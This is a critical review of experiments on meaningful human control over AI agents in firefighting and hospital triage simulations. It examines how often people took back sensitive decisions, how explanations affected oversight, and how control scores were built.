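Signal detection theory therefore combines the hit rate, *H*, with the false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of routine decisions that the officer takes back. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve:

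- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well the officer tells sensitive decisions from routine ones. The second, *c*, measures how much evidence the officer needs before stepping in. An officer who takes back 80% of both sensitive and routine decisions has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −0.84. This officer intervenes readily but cannot tell the two kinds apart. Another officer, who takes back 50% of sensitive decisions and 5% of routine ones, has a *d′* of 1.64 and a *c* of 0.82. This second officer takes back fewer of the sensitive decisions but is much better at telling them from routine ones.

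To count hits and misses, researchers need a standard for which decisions the agent should not make. Verhagen and colleagues used the survey's comfort threshold of 4.2. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) similarly argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that people can detect unfair outputs only relative to a chosen standard of fairness.

### How many sensitive decisions people took back

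With the more autonomous agent, participants took back an average of 26.99% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people struggled to act on their responsibility, and recommend involving them in more decisions. The less autonomous agent never kept a decision above 3.5, so participants had no decisions in that range to take back.

The standard deviation was 29.70 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Some participants must have taken back far more of these decisions than others, but part of this variation is probably chance. Each participant faced only about four of them, judging from the number of observations in the published graph. If everyone had the same 27% chance of taking back each one, the standard deviation would still be about 22 points.

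A miss in this experiment meant that a participant left a sensitive decision with the agent, which was the wrong party to make it by the researchers' standard. The agent may well have decided correctly, though, because both agents followed the firefighting guidelines.

This makes the result hard to compare with experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode about 40% of incorrect advice when they received no explanation. The firefighting participants might have intervened more often if the agent had been about to make an obvious mistake.

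### What the agents explained

One of the three groups saw only the agents' basic messages. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the predicted moral sensitivity. Verhagen and colleagues calculated these contributions with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

SHAP starts from a typical prediction, usually the average, and calculates how far each feature moves it up or down. Adding these contributions to the starting value gives the actual prediction. Suppose that, on average, there are 45 minutes left when a rescue decision is made, half the victims are close to the fire's source, and the temperature is below the safety threshold half the time. The rescue formula then gives a baseline of 3.025.

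A victim might be far from the source, with 40 minutes left and a temperature above the threshold. If the features vary independently, the time adds 0.25 to the baseline, the temperature adds 0.955 and the distance adds 0.24, for a total of 4.47. The chart would show temperature as the main reason for the high estimate.

The third group saw possible good and bad consequences of both options. In a rescue, for example, sending in a crew might save the victim but injure the crew, while staying out would protect the crew but the victim could die. Verhagen and colleagues made this explanation look as similar to the chart as possible, so any difference between the two groups should come mainly from the content.

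The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the study, using their knowledge of the tasks. A real robot would have to work out the consequences during the fire and could mislead the officer by leaving out an important danger.

### The effect of explaining consequences

Participants who saw the consequences changed more of the agents' allocations than the other two groups did. Their average rank for agreement in behaviour was 59.02, compared with 78.14 for those who saw feature contributions and 80.34 for those who received no additional information. Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level. Verhagen and colleagues had predicted this effect only for the more autonomous agent, but they found no sign that it depended on the agent's autonomy.

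They then compared how often participants left the allocation of individual decisions alone, took the decision back or gave it to the agent. These choices were associated with the explanations (*χ²*(4) = 27.90, *p* < 0.0001). People who saw the consequences took back more decisions than expected, and people without additional information took back fewer.

The overall association was small, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But this figure covers every decision, including routine ones and those the agent had already handed over, so the effect on the sensitive decisions the agent kept could be larger.

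The very low *p* value also overstates the certainty of the result. The test treats about 1,900 decisions as independent, but they came from only 72 people, and a person who overrides the agent once may be more likely to do so again. The comparison of participants' agreement rates avoids this problem and gives weaker evidence.

The explanations mattered most for sensitive decisions. With the more autonomous agent, people who saw the consequences took back a larger share of decisions once moral sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups showed flat trends. If those trends were flat across the whole scale, people in these groups took back sensitive decisions about as often as routine ones. Their *d′* would then be close to zero, which would be more worrying than a low hit rate.

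Explaining the consequences may have helped people tell the decisions apart, but it probably also made them readier to intervene, since they took back more decisions at most levels of sensitivity. An interface can make people readier to respond without making them better at telling cases apart. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. An AI recommendation lowered how much evidence people needed to accept a theme, and adding an explanation also lowered it. Neither had a significant effect on overall accuracy or on how well people told real themes from false ones.

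The pattern above 4.1 is also uncertain. Verhagen and colleagues plotted it without reporting a statistical test of the trend, and each point in the graph represents about 25 decisions on average, and sometimes only 12. Many of the decisions in this range were probably choices of tactic in the task where participants did not know the number of victims, so people may have reacted to the consequences listed for that choice rather than to moral sensitivity itself.

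### Why this differs from other research on explanations

Explanations often make people accept an AI's advice whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no detectable effect on how often people overrode incorrect advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people without AI experience who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

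Even information about outcomes can have this effect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 29.1% of incorrect recommendations when they saw predicted outcomes, compared with an average of 35.1% across all conditions. The opposite happened in the firefighting experiment.

One possible reason is that the firefighting explanations described the good and bad consequences of both options without supporting either. Participants also had to judge who should decide, and a reminder that lives are at stake gives people a reason to decide themselves, even if the agent would choose well.

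The feature contributions may have had little effect because participants could not judge them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people override an AI when their own intuitions about the outcome, the features or the AI's limitations give them a reason to. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance in that study. A layperson understands what it means for a victim to die, but has little basis for judging whether the temperature should add 0.955 to a score. An experienced firefighter might find the chart more useful.

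### When agreement is a good sign

Verhagen and colleagues welcome people's higher agreement with the less autonomous agent and also the lower agreement that results from explaining consequences, because the latter suggests that people are taking responsibility. Both interpretations can be right, but we cannot tell from the agreement rate whether they are. People may disagree because the agent divided the decisions badly or because they are supervising it well, and often both are true.

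Suppose an agent keeps ten decisions, including two sensitive ones it should have handed over. One participant takes back the two sensitive decisions. Another takes back two routine decisions and leaves the sensitive ones with the agent. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, although the first made no mistakes and the second made four.

Research on AI advice has the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It excluded studies that used only measures such as accuracy or agreement with the AI, because people who agree with a highly accurate system may simply be complying with it.

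By the researchers' standard, participants in the firefighting experiment agreed with the more autonomous agent too often. If about four of a participant's 13 decisions fell between 4.2 and 5.0, someone who took back exactly those four would have agreed with the agent about 69% of the time. With the less autonomous agent, the ideal rate was 100%, so the lower agreement with the more autonomous agent need not reflect a general preference for being involved.

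The standard is not entirely consistent. For a decision with a sensitivity of 3.9, Verhagen and colleagues counted two opposite actions as inefficient interventions: taking the decision back when the more autonomous agent had kept it, and giving it back when the less autonomous agent had handed it over. So their standard assigned the same decision to the agent in one case and to the person in the other. For decisions with sensitivities between 3.5 and 4.2, the scoring mostly rewarded people for accepting the agent's choice of who should decide.

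People may also override an agent without disapproving of it. Explaining consequences led people to take back more decisions, but had no detectable effect on their agreement in the questionnaire, their trust or their overall score for meaningful human control. Some people may have thought the agent was competent but still felt they should make a decision about someone's life themselves.

The interviews offer some support for the idea that people take back decisions they think the agent should not make. Verhagen and colleagues interviewed 22 of the 72 participants, one of whom had taken a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". People who saw the consequences gave control and responsibility as a reason five times, while those who received no additional information never did.

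In his dissertation, Verhagen concludes that people take on more moral responsibility when agents explain potential consequences. But in the interviews, moral responsibility also came up as a reason four times among people who saw feature contributions, and they did not take back noticeably more decisions than people without extra information. The interviews therefore do little to explain why explaining consequences worked better than showing feature contributions.

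### Why people left sensitive decisions with the agent

Trust is one explanation for the misses. Interviewees who had not intervened mostly said they trusted the agents and found them competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had received. However, their answers covered all the decisions they left alone, including the many routine ones. Trust also cannot fully explain the misses, because explaining consequences increased interventions without detectably reducing trust.

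Being too busy may also have kept participants from intervening, especially as leaving a decision with the agent took no effort, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The more autonomous agent handed them only two or three decisions in 15 minutes, and participants who were given consequences to read intervened more, despite the extra reading.

Others may not have noticed that the agent was keeping sensitive decisions for itself. The messages included this information, but almost half of participants did not notice that one agent kept far more decisions than the other. In the 2024 focus group, all five experts thought it important to know why an operator is unaware. An operator who had no means of noticing should not be held responsible. Verhagen and colleagues suggest more training for an operator who lacks experience.

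Finally, participants may have seen what the agent was doing and not objected. The threshold of 4.2 is an average, so many people would have been content to leave the agent a decision with a sensitivity of 4.3. If everyone had taken back only what they were uncomfortable leaving to the agent, we might expect them to take back roughly half of the decisions just above the threshold, and more as sensitivity increased. A rate of 27% still looks low by that standard, but much less so than against an ideal of 100%.

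Verhagen and colleagues note that participants who saw consequences intervened notably more often from 4.2 onwards, which suggests that at least some of them used a similar threshold.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants beforehand which decisions they would leave to the agent, then counting a miss only when someone fails to take back a decision they had wanted to make themselves. They could also pause the task after the agent keeps a sensitive decision and ask participants who is making it. The distinction would matter to a fire brigade because an alert could help an officer who had not noticed that the robot was making the decision, but would do little for one who had noticed and was happy to let it.

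## Does a less autonomous agent give people more control, or only a higher score?

Verhagen and colleagues combined five measurements of each participant in the firefighting experiment into a single score for meaningful human control. The score averaged 50.58% with the less autonomous agent and 46.90% with the more autonomous one. The difference is small, and part of it comes from how the score treats decisions that people fail to take back. But there is a good argument that people do have more control over an agent that leaves them fewer decisions to take back.

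### Three ways to measure control

Nobody can observe meaningful human control directly, and researchers disagree about which signs of it to measure.

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. *Subjective control* is how much people feel in control of the team. *Normative control* is their ability to make the team follow guidelines set by an outside authority, and *moral control* is their ability to make it follow their own values.

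In the triage simulation, the researchers measured subjective control with a questionnaire and by showing participants four of their earlier decisions and asking how content they were with those decisions. For normative control, they counted the decisions that an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience judged to comply with the triage guidelines. For moral control, they scored a decision 1 if it matched the values the participant had stated beforehand, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated to them.

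Each measure has weaknesses. A participant may be content with how the team distributed care without having any control over the agent. The nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left, so a participant who broke a guideline to keep the last intensive care bed for someone sicker could lose marks for good judgement. But Van den Bosch and colleagues report the three components separately, so readers can see when people feel in control of a team that is ignoring the guidelines.

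Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from the design of the system. They propose four properties:

- The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays within it.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other, including who is in control at the moment.
- People have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
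- The AI's actions are linked to the decisions of people who know they are responsible, so that an investigator can trace a harm back to those decisions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system that has all four still may not be. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the case. A person should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on an AI's recommendations has authority but doesn't really exercise control.

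In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) turned three of the properties into questions for 24 people, who steered a partly automated car past slower traffic in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, and only the driver could prevent a crash. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had felt, how well the car had understood their intentions and how responsible they had felt.

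George and colleagues compared these ratings with recordings of the steering. The more the driver and the automation worked against each other at the wheel, the less the driver felt understood by the car. They consider this preliminary evidence for their method because the participants were few and similar to one another.

The *cascade* also comes from research on automated driving. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* uses it to assess the tracing condition, and a separate scale of human reasons to assess tracking. An evaluator rates how much operational control is exercised, how involved a person is, how well they can understand and interact with the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. A higher rating cannot make up for a lower one before it, so the final score is the lowest of the four. This makes sense for many failures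 of control, such as when a driver knows how the car works but cannot take over because they are asleep.

The cascade covers only tracing, so a high score does not show that a system responds to anybody's moral reasons. Verhagen and colleagues note that covering only tracing may be enough if Veluwenkamp is right that tracing alone determines who is responsible.

### What the experts advised

Before the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group, mainly about how to measure control. The participants were two experts from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors. All five had published on meaningful human control. They met online for about an hour and a half and responded to six deliberately provocative statements.

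Most of them considered the cascade useful, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They opposed setting a pass mark and thought designers should aim for the highest score they can get. They agreed that researchers should look at every component, because a single score leaves out information.

An example from Verhagen and colleagues shows what a final score can leave out. Over the four steps of the cascade, an overloaded operator's running score is 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced operator's is 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's only problem is that they cannot interact with the robot. The inexperienced operator interacts with the robot poorly, understands it poorly and has a weak grasp of their own responsibility. The overloaded operator's score may therefore be easier to improve, even though it is lower.

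The experts were wary of judging control by results. Someone in full control can make a mistake, and a rescue can go well without anybody controlling it. Outcomes over many situations are better evidence of control, though still indirect. Two experts pointed out that researchers can assess control without quantifying it.

This was one conversation, and a single researcher coded the transcript. The conversation is better evidence of what specialists consider sensible than of whether the cascade measures control.

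Verhagen and colleagues followed only part of the advice. In 2025 they set no pass mark, and they reported how often each component was the lowest but not its average. They had planned to measure interaction by the hit rate, but the score they used also counts unnecessary interventions as mistakes, although two of the experts had thought these hardly mattered. They had also planned to interview people to assess their understanding of their responsibility, but used two questionnaire items instead.

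### How the firefighting score works

The score has five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Verhagen and colleagues measured involvement and understanding by pausing each task after five and ten minutes to ask multiple-choice questions.

| Component | How Verhagen and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|
| *a*. Operational control | Seven questionnaire items, for example on time pressure and keeping an overview |
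| *b*. Involvement | Eight questions about the situation, such as how many victims the team had rescued |
| *c*. Understanding of the agent | Eight questions about the agent, such as what it would do next |
| *d*. Interaction with the agent | The rate at which the participant correctly changed or accepted the agent's allocations |
| *e*. Understanding of moral responsibility | Two questionnaire items on how responsible the participant and the agent were for bad outcomes |

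The control score, *C*, is calculated in steps:

*C* = min(min(min(*a*, *b*), min(*c*, *d*)), *e*)

Suppose a participant scores 0.70 for operational control, 0.60 for involvement, 0.55 for understanding, 0.95 for interaction and 0.75 for responsibility. *C* is the lowest of these scores, 0.55. If interaction falls to 0.40 and nothing else changes, *C* falls to 0.40.

The result is always the lowest of the five, whatever the order of the steps. Interaction could have fallen from 0.95 to 0.56 without affecting *C*. A participant could also become much better at four components and still get the same score.

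A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that someone had half the control they could have had. The lowest of five imperfect measurements also tends to be too low, since one unlucky result can bring it down. The score is more useful for comparing two agents than for judging either alone.

Understanding most often determined the score, as it was the lowest component in 39.46% of cases. Some of the understanding questions tested memory, such as which victim the agent had found in a certain office. Others tested knowledge of the allocation rule that both agents shared, but not of each agent's threshold. So a participant could get full marks for understanding without knowing which agent kept more decisions.

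### The control scores

Verhagen and colleagues predicted that people would have more control over the less autonomous agent, and the result supported this (*F* = 4.98, *p* < 0.05, effect size 0.26). The difference of 3.68 percentage points is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 10.46 points for the less autonomous agent and 11.97 for the more autonomous one). The test statistic implies a *p* of about 0.03, which would not meet the 0.01 cutoff that the result for moral trust met.

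The agents' explanations had no detectable effect on the score (*F* = 1.76, *p* = 0.17), although people who saw the potential consequences took back more decisions. The score uses only the lowest component, which may have hidden an improvement. Interaction was the lowest component in 4.00% of cases for people who saw the consequences, compared with 16.33% for those who received no additional information. But operational control was the lowest in 24.00% of cases for the first group and 16.33% for the second. People who saw the consequences may have supervised the agent better but found the task harder to manage.

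The lowest component also differed between the two agents.

| Lowest component | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 26.03% | 12.16% |
| Interaction | 1.37% | 18.92% |
| Understanding, involvement or responsibility | 72.60% | 68.92% |

The interaction percentages match 1 case out of 73 and 14 out of 74. There were only 72 participants, so the extra cases are presumably ties.

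Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the less autonomous agent placed higher demands on people, so operational control was more often their lowest-scoring component. This is plausible, but the percentages do not establish it. Normally only one component can be the lowest, so if interaction is the lowest more often, another component must be the lowest less often. Participants could have found both agents equally demanding and still produced these figures. Comparing the average scores for operational control would show whether the demands were equal.

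### Whether the difference comes from the scoring

The same behaviour can earn different interaction scores with the two agents. A participant who makes every decision the agent hands over but never changes who decides gets a perfect score with the less autonomous agent, because the scoring counts only changes to that agent's allocations as mistakes. With the more autonomous agent, the same participant is marked as making a mistake every time the agent keeps a decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0.

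If four of 13 decisions fall in that range and every decision counts equally, the participant's interaction score drops from 1 to 9/13, or about 0.69. The score drops because the more autonomous agent lets the participant make a kind of mistake that is impossible with the other agent, not because the participant has become less attentive or skilled.

It is unclear how much of the difference in control this explains. A score of 0.69 is well above the average control score, so it would rarely be the lowest component. Since interaction was the lowest in about 14 cases, those participants must have made other mistakes too, or the missed decisions must have counted for more than in this calculation. To account for the whole difference between the agents, interaction would have had to lower those scores by an average of about 19 percentage points, which is possible but would be a large effect.

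Those who want people to make the sensitive decisions can reply that needing fewer interventions is itself a gain in control. An officer has more say over a rescue if the robot asks what to do than if the officer has to notice, in the middle of a fire, that the robot is about to decide. One expert in the focus group similarly said that an operator with the authority and capability to intervene is strictly speaking in control, but that this control is not necessarily meaningful if the operator is unaware of the moral stakes.

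The reply is persuasive because participants took back only about a quarter of the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous agent kept. If they had taken back all of them and made no other mistakes, their interaction score would have been perfect with both agents. So although the scoring made a lower score possible with the more autonomous agent, participants' behaviour determined whether they got one.

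However, this gain comes from the allocation threshold, not from anything people do better when an agent is less autonomous, so Verhagen and colleagues could have predicted it without an experiment. It would be more informative to know whether people also follow the situation, understand the agent or manage the task better when they make more of the decisions, but the published results do not show this. Recalculating the score without the interaction component would help and would not require a new experiment.

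Handing over a decision improves control only if the person also makes it properly. The interaction score does not distinguish an officer who weighs the danger to the crew from one who clicks the first button. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues proposed checking how many outcomes followed firefighting guidelines, such as those on sending crews into extreme heat, but the 2025 score includes no such check.

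Another way to assess control is to measure how much people influence outcomes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) estimates how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcomes. The firefighting experiment can show little about this influence, because nearly every victim survived with either agent.

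### Combining questionnaires with behaviour

The five components come from different kinds of evidence. Operational control and responsibility are self-reported, involvement and understanding are quiz results, and interaction comes from the software's log. Taking the lowest assumes that the five numbers are comparable, so that a middling answer about time pressure is as bad as getting half the quiz questions wrong, but nothing in the experiment establishes this.

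The operational control questionnaire also covers more than control. Four of its seven items closely match items that Van den Bosch and colleagues use to measure "moral load", the effort of dealing with moral considerations. The four items cover whether people felt responsible for those in danger, had to decide when the guidelines were inconclusive, made choices they would not want to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable with some of their choices.

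The questionnaire may put the less autonomous agent at a disadvantage if discomfort lowers the control score, as it presumably does. That agent leaves the officer more decisions about people's lives, which a conscientious person might well find uncomfortable. The officer who feels worst about leaving a victim behind may be the one who had the most control over the decision. This bias would be in the opposite direction to the one in the interaction score.

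The responsibility component has a more basic problem. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as losing victims, and how morally responsible they held the agent. Verhagen and colleagues state that they averaged the two ratings.

Taken literally, this gives odd results. Someone who takes full responsibility and assigns none to the agent answers 7 and 1, which averages 4 and converts to 0.5. Someone who blames only the agent also gets 0.5. Only someone who holds both fully responsible gets a 1. Yet 7 and 1 is the best possible answer on the view of Verhagen and colleagues, who want people to understand that they are responsible themselves and do not want explanations to lead them to hold the agent accountable.

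The researchers may have reversed the answers about the agent before averaging, so that answers of 7 and 1 would give a score of 1, but neither the method description nor the questionnaire in the appendix mentions this. If they did not reverse them, anyone who gave the best answer could have a control score of at most 50%, which is close to the average for both agents. This error would not necessarily favour the less autonomous agent. If people blamed the more autonomous agent more, the averaging would have raised their control scores for that agent and hidden part of the difference.

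Reporting the components separately, as the experts recommended, would avoid most of these problems. A fire brigade choosing between the two robots would learn more from seeing which components were weaker with each robot than from a four-point difference in a combined score.

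## Do people and agents make better triage decisions when people decide more?

The firefighting experiment shows little about the quality of people's decisions, because nearly every victim survived with either agent. Two simulations of hospital triage are more informative because patients could die after a bad or slow decision. Each participant worked in four conditions: alone, with an agent that gave advice, with one that took some of the patients, and with one that decided everything.

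Van der Waa and colleagues ran the first study in November 2020 with seven Dutch health professionals, four who had experience of triage as volunteers and three who worked in hospitals. The participants thought aloud during the task and discussed it afterwards in interviews, so the study is mainly about how each arrangement felt. Van den Bosch and colleagues used a similar task in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background. Their study, published in 2025, measured the decisions themselves. Teams followed the triage guidelines most closely when the person and the agent shared the patients, and least closely when the person worked alone.

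### The shortage of beds

In each round of the 2025 study, 16 patients with a pandemic virus arrived at a hospital with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each patient had to go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and more had severe symptoms than intensive care could take. New patients kept arriving, and those still waiting got sicker and could die. A card described each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, profession and family situation. Participants followed a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for such a crisis and relied on their own values when the guidelines did not settle a case.

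Dutch hospitals feared this shortage, but it never came. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) describes the real guidelines. Doctors first apply medical criteria such as frailty and chance of survival. If too many patients remain, priority goes to health workers who caught the virus at work while protective equipment was scarce, then to younger age groups, and finally to whoever wins a draw. According to *The development of Dutch COVID-19 ICU triage guidelines*, age was contentious even as a late tie-breaker, and some politicians opposed it at first.

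The seven professionals rated the simulation's realism at about 76 out of 100, both for the task and for its pressures, although two found the pace too fast. Real triage would also involve more people. When Abma and colleagues gave fictitious patients to eight hospital teams, the teams took 56 minutes on average to rank eight patients.

The two studies used the same team designs but divided the shared work differently. In the 2021 study, the agent proposed who should take each patient, while in the 2025 one, the person assigned patients to the agent.

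| Team design | What the person did in 2021 | What the person did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Decided on every patient | Decided on every patient |
| Decision support | Decided on every patient after seeing survival statistics and advice | The same, with a warning that the advice might contain errors |
| Dynamic task allocation | Took the patients the agent proposed, and could change the division | Gave some patients to the agent and decided on the rest |
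| Supervised autonomy | Stated their values beforehand, then watched without being able to overrule | Stated their values beforehand, then had no influence on the decisions |

### How the agents turned values into decisions

Ten people without medical expertise had chosen care for each patient as if beds were unlimited. The 2021 advising agent recommended their most common choice, or the next most common if no suitable bed was free.

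The agents that made decisions scored each patient, starting at 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild ones. They added 0.25 for each of the professional's stated preferences that the patient matched and subtracted 0.25 for each that the patient did not. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 to the ward, and the others home.

Suppose a doctor gives priority to people under 60 and to people with children. A 45-year-old mother with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so the agent sends her to intensive care. Without the doctor's preferences she would score 2 and go to the ward. A childless 70-year-old with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25, which is also 2.5. If only one intensive care bed is left, the agent that shares the work passes both patients to the doctor, while the autonomous agent gives the bed to whichever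 patient comes first.

If the doctor also gives priority to medical staff, the mother scores 2.75 if she is a nurse. The 70-year-old, a retired teacher, drops to 2.25 and goes to the ward even if intensive care has a free bed. A doctor who meant these preferences only as tie-breakers would presumably object to this result.

Van den Bosch and colleagues changed the rule so that their agents rated a patient's fitness, age, profession, gender and family situation from −1 to 1 and added the average of the five ratings to the same starting score. Patients now needed 3 points for intensive care and 2 for the ward.

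In the paper's example, the participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients both have moderate symptoms and low fitness. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian scores 1.2, so the agent sends him home. A married 62-year-old nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

The new limits equal the starting scores, so any net negative rating moves a patient down a level. For example, if a participant states no preferences, the agent uses the guidelines' values for age, which give −0.5 at 65. A 65-year-old librarian with severe symptoms and average fitness then scores 3 − 0.5/5 = 2.9 and goes to the ward, even if an intensive care bed is free. Under the 2021 rule, the same patient would score 3 and go to intensive care. In the real guidelines, age matters only if the medical criteria don't settle the choice.

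### What the health professionals experienced

Most of the professionals liked decision support best, but the paper's counts conflict. Three of the seven preferred it outright, and two wanted to combine it with shared work. Five ranked it first, yet van der Waa and colleagues also write that all of them preferred it. Their usual reason was that they kept complete control over the decisions. They found the work strenuous, but most felt they could cope with the time pressure.

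These participants may have had less control than they felt they had. They took the advice as confirmation when it matched their own opinion, but many changed their minds when it differed, because they assumed it reflected what doctors generally decide. One said, "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from the ten people without medical expertise.

The professionals appreciated that sharing the patients with the agent was faster, and one deliberately left patients to it so that they would get care sooner. But five found it hard to keep track of all the patients. The agent could fill the last intensive care bed while they were considering someone else, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Two others relied on the agent because they had seen it follow their stated values, and felt this gave them more time for their own patients. All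 the professionals valued being able to change how the patients were divided.

All seven participants were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent. Six liked this design least, and the seventh favoured it only if the person could overrule the agent. One said they did not feel part of a team because they played no role in the decisions. Several saw that the agent was following the values they had given it, but one of them said they still did not always agree with its decisions.

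None of the professionals felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control. This is evidence against the prediction that people will feel in control of an autonomous agent they have instructed. But the instructions were crude, and the professionals could not revise them after seeing the results. They also had good reason to doubt a rule that could put family situation ahead of severe symptoms.

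The professionals rated their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being from 1 to 5, averaging 4.58 with decision support and 4.16 with shared work. Van der Waa and colleagues report that people felt least responsible with the autonomous agent, but give no average for it. In a group this small, two or three people could produce the 0.42 difference by each answering one point lower. One person also missed the shared round because of a technical fault. The rounds always came in the same order, from working alone to full agent autonomy, so fatigue or familiarity could have contributed to the difference.

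The interviews are more convincing than the averages, because people explained that they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's. Van der Waa and colleagues see two problems for designers: people who feel no responsibility for an agent have little motivation to supervise it, and people who do feel responsible may take on more decisions than they can handle.

### Why few of them read the explanations

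The agents could explain how confident they were, which patient features influenced them, and why they favoured one option over another. The professionals found these explanations useful in retrospect but rarely used them during the task, mainly because they had no time. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

With decision support, participants rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.38 out of 5, but said they had been too rushed to judge them properly. They made more use of the survival statistics, and five of them missed having these when they moved on to shared work. Some suggested replacing the text with pictures.

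Trust in the agent also discouraged professionals from reading its explanations. One ignored them because the agent was supposed to represent other doctors. Van der Waa and colleagues had included the explanations partly to prevent people from trusting the agent too much, but someone who already trusts it has little reason to read them. Professionals who asked for an explanation most often did so because they disagreed with the agent.

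Participants in the firefighting experiment took back more decisions when the agent explained the potential consequences. The more autonomous agent gave them at most a handful of decisions in 15 minutes, so they had more time to read. A hospital could not expect the same benefit if its doctors had to read explanations while their patients got worse.

### Which design led to the best decisions

Only 54% of all decisions in the 2025 study met the ambulance nurse's standard for complying with the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the low figure to the shortage of beds, which often made it impossible to give patients the care the guidelines called for. The simulation also calculated how many patients were still alive after one simulated day.

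The table compares the designs two at a time. The *t* statistic is the average difference between two designs divided by its standard error. With 21 participants, a value above 2.09 is significant at the 0.05 level.

| Designs compared | Compliance with guidelines | Number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support and no agent | Higher with decision support (*t* = 3.15) | Higher with decision support (*t* = 7.1) |
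| Shared work and no agent | Higher with shared work (*t* = 5.58) | Higher with shared work (*t* = 2.26) |
| Autonomous agent and no agent | No significant difference (*t* = 1.57) | No significant difference (*t* = 2.03) |
| Shared work and decision support | Higher with shared work (*t* = 3.31) | Probably higher with decision support (*t* = 2.81) |
| Decision support and autonomous agent | Higher with decision support (*t* = 2.76) | Higher with decision support (*t* = 8.60) |
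| Shared work and autonomous agent | Higher with shared work (*t* = 8.37) | Higher with shared work (*t* = 4.94) |

Shared work led to the highest compliance. A strict correction for six comparisons would raise the cutoff for *t* to about 2.9. Compliance would still be significantly higher with shared work than with every other design, but decision support's lead over the autonomous agent would no longer be significant.

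The designs rank somewhat differently on patient survival. More patients survived under both designs in which people made decisions with an agent's help than under the autonomous agent. Survival seems to have been highest with decision support, judging by how clearly it differed from the other designs, but its lead over shared work would not be statistically significant after the correction.

The survivors' health also differed between the autonomous agent and two of the other designs, shared work and working alone. This difference is hard to interpret because the survivors' average health can be better under a design where more of the sickest patients die.

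### Whether the designs caused these differences

Every participant worked without an agent first, so lack of practice could explain why compliance was lowest in that round. It cannot explain the differences among the three designs with an agent, because Van den Bosch and colleagues randomized the order of those designs.

A bigger problem is that each design had its own series of 16 patients, the same for every participant. The researchers tried to make the four series similar, but if the nurse accepted more options for the patients in the shared round, compliance would have been higher in that round whoever made the decisions. They could check this without new participants by running the autonomous agent on all four series. If it complied much more often on the patients from the shared round, those patients were probably easier.

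The nurse's judgement is also only one opinion. Abma and colleagues found that trained hospital teams ranked patients in broadly similar ways, but two teams ranked one patient first, another ranked the same patient sixth, and a fourth refused to admit the patient. The teams disagreed partly because their hospitals could offer different treatments.

Participants may also have broken the guidelines on purpose to keep intensive care beds free for worse cases. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe many did, but acknowledge that their design cannot confirm this or show whether it helped.

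The autonomous agent's results depend mostly on its formula. Participants could not affect its decisions after answering the questions about their values, so its compliance measures how well the formula matched the nurse's opinion. Some of its mistakes may come from limits that sent severely ill patients to the ward for the slightest negative rating. A better formula would have raised the score without giving participants more control. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence against autonomous agents in general, though it is a good reason not to let this one decide alone.

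### What participants felt and what the abstract claims

Participants reported a lower moral load, meaning that moral considerations weighed on them less, with the autonomous agent than in any other round. They also liked that round least and found it less believable than the other rounds with an agent. The published *p* values for liking and believability are below 0.001, but the test statistics imply values of about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant.

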